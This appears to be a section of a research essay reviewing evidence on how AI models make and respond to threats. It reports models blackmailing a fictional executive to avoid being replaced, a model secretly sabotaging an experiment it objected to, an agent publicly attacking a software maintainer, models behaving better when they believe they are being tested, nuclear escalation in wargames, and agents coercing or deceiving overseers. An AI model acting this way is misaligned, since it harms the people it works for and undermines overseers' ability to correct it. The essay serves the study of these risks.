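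An AI making such threats might do better if it demanded something smaller than resources. Both sides of the nuclear debate accept that nuclear weapons are more useful for deterring an attack than for compelling a change, and the rogue AI in Shulman's scenario at first demands only that governments leave its servers alone. Governments could agree to that without handing anything over, and the AI could use the time to grow.

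## How present AI systems make threats and respond to them

In Shulman's scenario, a rogue AI uses a threat to stop people from shutting it down. Language models have made the same demand in experiments, but they threatened only to reveal a secret.

Researchers have tested fairly often whether a model will make a threat. They have done only a little testing of whether a model acting for other people will give in to one, and hardly any of whether a model will carry out its threat after a refusal.

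Of the evidence on present AI systems, the findings on how they give in to threats may apply best to a threat against Earth. The systems receiving that threat would be human-aligned, as today's commercial models are at least meant to be, while the AI making it would be unaligned, which companies try to train their models not to be.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence that models use extortion comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several AI companies, including Anthropic's Claude models. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled a fictional company's email. From the messages it learned that Kyle, an executive, planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but most did at least some of the time, threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement.

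In one version, the company's new direction also conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. In another, the replacement had the same goals but performed better. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model, and the table gives the blackmail rates for some of them.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
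| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. The models were therefore using the secret for a purpose. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle 37% of the time.

In some runs, a model harmed Kyle without demanding anything. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once posed as an automated security system and wrote to Kyle's wife to create a crisis that would distract him. This was sabotage, because the model expected the harm itself to stop the replacement.

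The main criticism of the study is that it left the models few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes someone who worked on the scenarios, who recalled that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial" and that each of these details mattered. Anthropic accepts that it forced models to choose between failure and harm. It adds that putting the important facts side by side may have encouraged models to use them.

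The rates therefore describe what models did when they had few alternatives. An AI that expected people to delete it might be in the same position, but one that could earn money and trade would have more options.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

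This suggests that tests could make models look safer than they are. But a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Claude also sorted the runs itself, so something that led it to call a run real might also have made blackmail more likely.

### What training changed

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Claude 4 models to Anthropic's safety training, which had covered almost nothing but chat and included no examples of a model using tools on its own. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes many science fiction stories about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

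The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. The model trained on those conversations also did better in a broader assessment.

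A low blackmail rate can be misleading if the company trained the model on material very similar to the test. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained that way.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, reports that five newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs of the original test, even when the instructions said that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed 94% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, an older small model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs of another scenario.

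So training can largely remove this behaviour in the situations people test. That is reassuring about models whose makers try to remove it, but it is weak evidence about an unaligned AI, because such training would have failed or never taken place.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new problems in recent models from six companies and reported four, none of which was blackmail. In one scenario, where the model had objected to an experiment it was helping to run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the staff would probably restart it.

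A model that can quietly get what it wants has no need to bargain, and a threat gives the target a chance to respond. Sabotage of this kind could therefore be more likely than extortion while AI systems still work inside companies. The evidence is limited, because the researchers were looking for failures and Gemini said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case, the MJ Rathbun incident. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code submitted by an autonomous AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In their account, the agent attacked without first offering to hold back in return for a concession, so this was coercion but not a conditional threat. None of the studies discussed here documents a conditional threat by an AI outside an experiment.

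### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Anthropic's account of its blackmail study doesn't describe any run in which Kyle refused and the model then had to decide whether to expose him. Longer simulations come closer to testing what happens after a refusal.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then act differently.

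The models threatened nuclear use readily. At least one side made a nuclear signal in every game, and both did in 95%. Models went on to carry out tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited attacks on military targets, in 95% of games. At least one side threatened a strategic attack on cities in 76% of games.

Their opponents seldom backed down. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". In 27% of cases the other side acted less aggressively on the next turn, though it might sometimes have done so without a threat. After an actual tactical strike, the figure was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% in an appendix.

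Even when models de-escalated, they never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

A human side that never conceded would deter extortion, but these games aren't good evidence that AI representatives would never concede. The scoring gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and some briefings included warnings that leaders would lose their allies or global standing if they backed down. There were also too few games to show that concessions would be rare enough. Even if each side of each game counted as an independent trial, 42 trials without a concession would be consistent with a true concession rate of up to about 7%, well above the 2% limit for deterring a demand for an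 even split.

Deadlines changed behaviour sharply, especially for GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When it was losing near the last turn, it reasoned that restraint meant certain defeat. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs just before an all-out strike.

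In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Payne also points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an AI's past restraint as proof that it is bluffing, since an AI that expects people to find and delete it also faces a deadline.

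The games provide some evidence about whether models do what they say. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, but in open-ended games it often failed to follow through on them. Claude made 34. It usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most aggressive ones went further than it had announced.

Believing each other's threats didn't make the models more cautious. When two copies of Claude played each other, both had high credibility, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and one copy had won by turn 7. This was only one game, but the escalation resembles the danger of a commitment race.

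This evidence doesn't show whether an extortionist would follow through. In Payne's games, a model often had an ordinary reason to carry out a threat, because doing so could win territory. An AI that had threatened Earth would have to decide whether to cause enormous harm when it could no longer gain anything by doing so.

### Models that act for someone else

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how models make threats and respond to them by instructing one model to coerce another. In three of their settings, one agent asked an overseer to approve something that broke the rules, such as code with a known security flaw. The first agent had tools that could penalize the overseer or increase the risk of harm to a named person. The threats were credible because the overseer saw an alert whenever the agent used these tools.

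Models differed greatly in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run of these three settings. Across all settings where the researchers told models to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The Claude models' low rate of threats therefore extends well beyond stories about blackmailing an executive.

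Threats had little effect on the overseers. Telling an agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, while telling it to deceive raised it by 31. Even the 6 points may be an overestimate, because coercing agents, unlike those in the comparison group, could keep trying after a rejection. The models that threatened most often did no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these settings.

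When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. In 77% of these rejections, they said it did not affect their decision. No overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents' arguments may have persuaded the overseers, or given them a respectable excuse for giving in to the threats.

This is roughly the firmness that a policy of refusing extortion requires. But the overseers held firm even when this put a person at risk, which could be a strength or a fault. Their job was to check a document against a set of rules, and the person's safety wasn't part of that job. An AI bargaining for people on a threatened planet would have to treat their safety as the main stake, and might then be much less firm.

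Another setting comes closer to bargaining on someone's behalf. Two agents had to arrange a meeting, each for its own user, and the researchers told one of them to use unfair pressure:

| What the researchers told the agent to do | It won its user's preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

An agent that negotiated fairly got its user's preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. So models sometimes give way, at their users' expense, to an agent making threats. Threats can't explain the whole increase over that rate, since agents told only to persuade succeeded more than a third of the time.

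Coercion also led many talks to break down, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tended to offer a compromise while the coercing agent held out for everything, so neither user got a meeting. The coercing agents had fewer turns than the others, so some of these talks might have succeeded with more time. A failure rate near 45% is a minor problem when users only lose a meeting, but it would be a disaster if failed talks meant a ruined Earth.

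Deception worked better than coercion in every setting where Smith and colleagues compared the two. This matters because an AI without a weapon could lie about having one. A human-aligned system might resist open pressure but still believe a false report that a plague was ready for release. Checking such claims may be at least as important as training the system not to give in to threats.

### Testing a threat that only one side fears

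Some of these threats were one-sided, since revealing an affair would hurt Kyle but not the model. But none of these studies had two bargaining parties share an environment that only one of them needed. All relied on role-play with little or no real stakes, and the models may have recognised many of the situations as tests.

An experiment could fill the gap with the 100-unit example:

1. One model represents real volunteers, who take home more money the more units it keeps. It starts with 99 units, all of which depend on a simulated ecosystem.
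2. The other model starts with 1 unit and doesn't need the ecosystem. It can work, trade or damage the ecosystem. Its instructions give it a goal but never mention threats, and it can make some progress honestly.
3. If it makes a threat and the representative refuses, the game continues until it has either done the damage or backed down. Doing the damage costs it a tenth of a unit and gains it nothing.
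4. The researchers repeat the game with one change at a time. In one version, both sides need the ecosystem. In another, the threatener profits from the damage. In a third, the volunteers can overrule their representative, and in a fourth the representative announces beforehand that it will never concede.

The researchers would record separately how often the second model made threats, how often it carried them out, and how often the representative conceded. They would also record how many units each side ended up with.

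The version in which both sides need the ecosystem would be especially informative because, in Nash's model, the threatener's own dependence changes the agreed split by only about half a unit. A much larger difference between the versions would suggest that the threat's credibility matters more than the disagreement outcome, at least among present AI models.

To show with 95% confidence that a representative conceded less than 2% of the time, the researchers would need about 150 independent threats with no concessions. That is manageable, since Smith and colleagues collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts from four of their settings. However, the scenarios would have to vary, because 150 runs of one story would mostly show how a model responds to that story.

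Making the stakes feel real would be harder. The researchers could set aside money to restore a wetland and cancel the donation if the model damaged the simulated ecosystem. The volunteers could lose something they cared about as well as their own pay, and some might ask their representative to give in. They still wouldn't be afraid for their lives, so the version in which they can overrule their representative would probably underestimate how often frightened people would concede.
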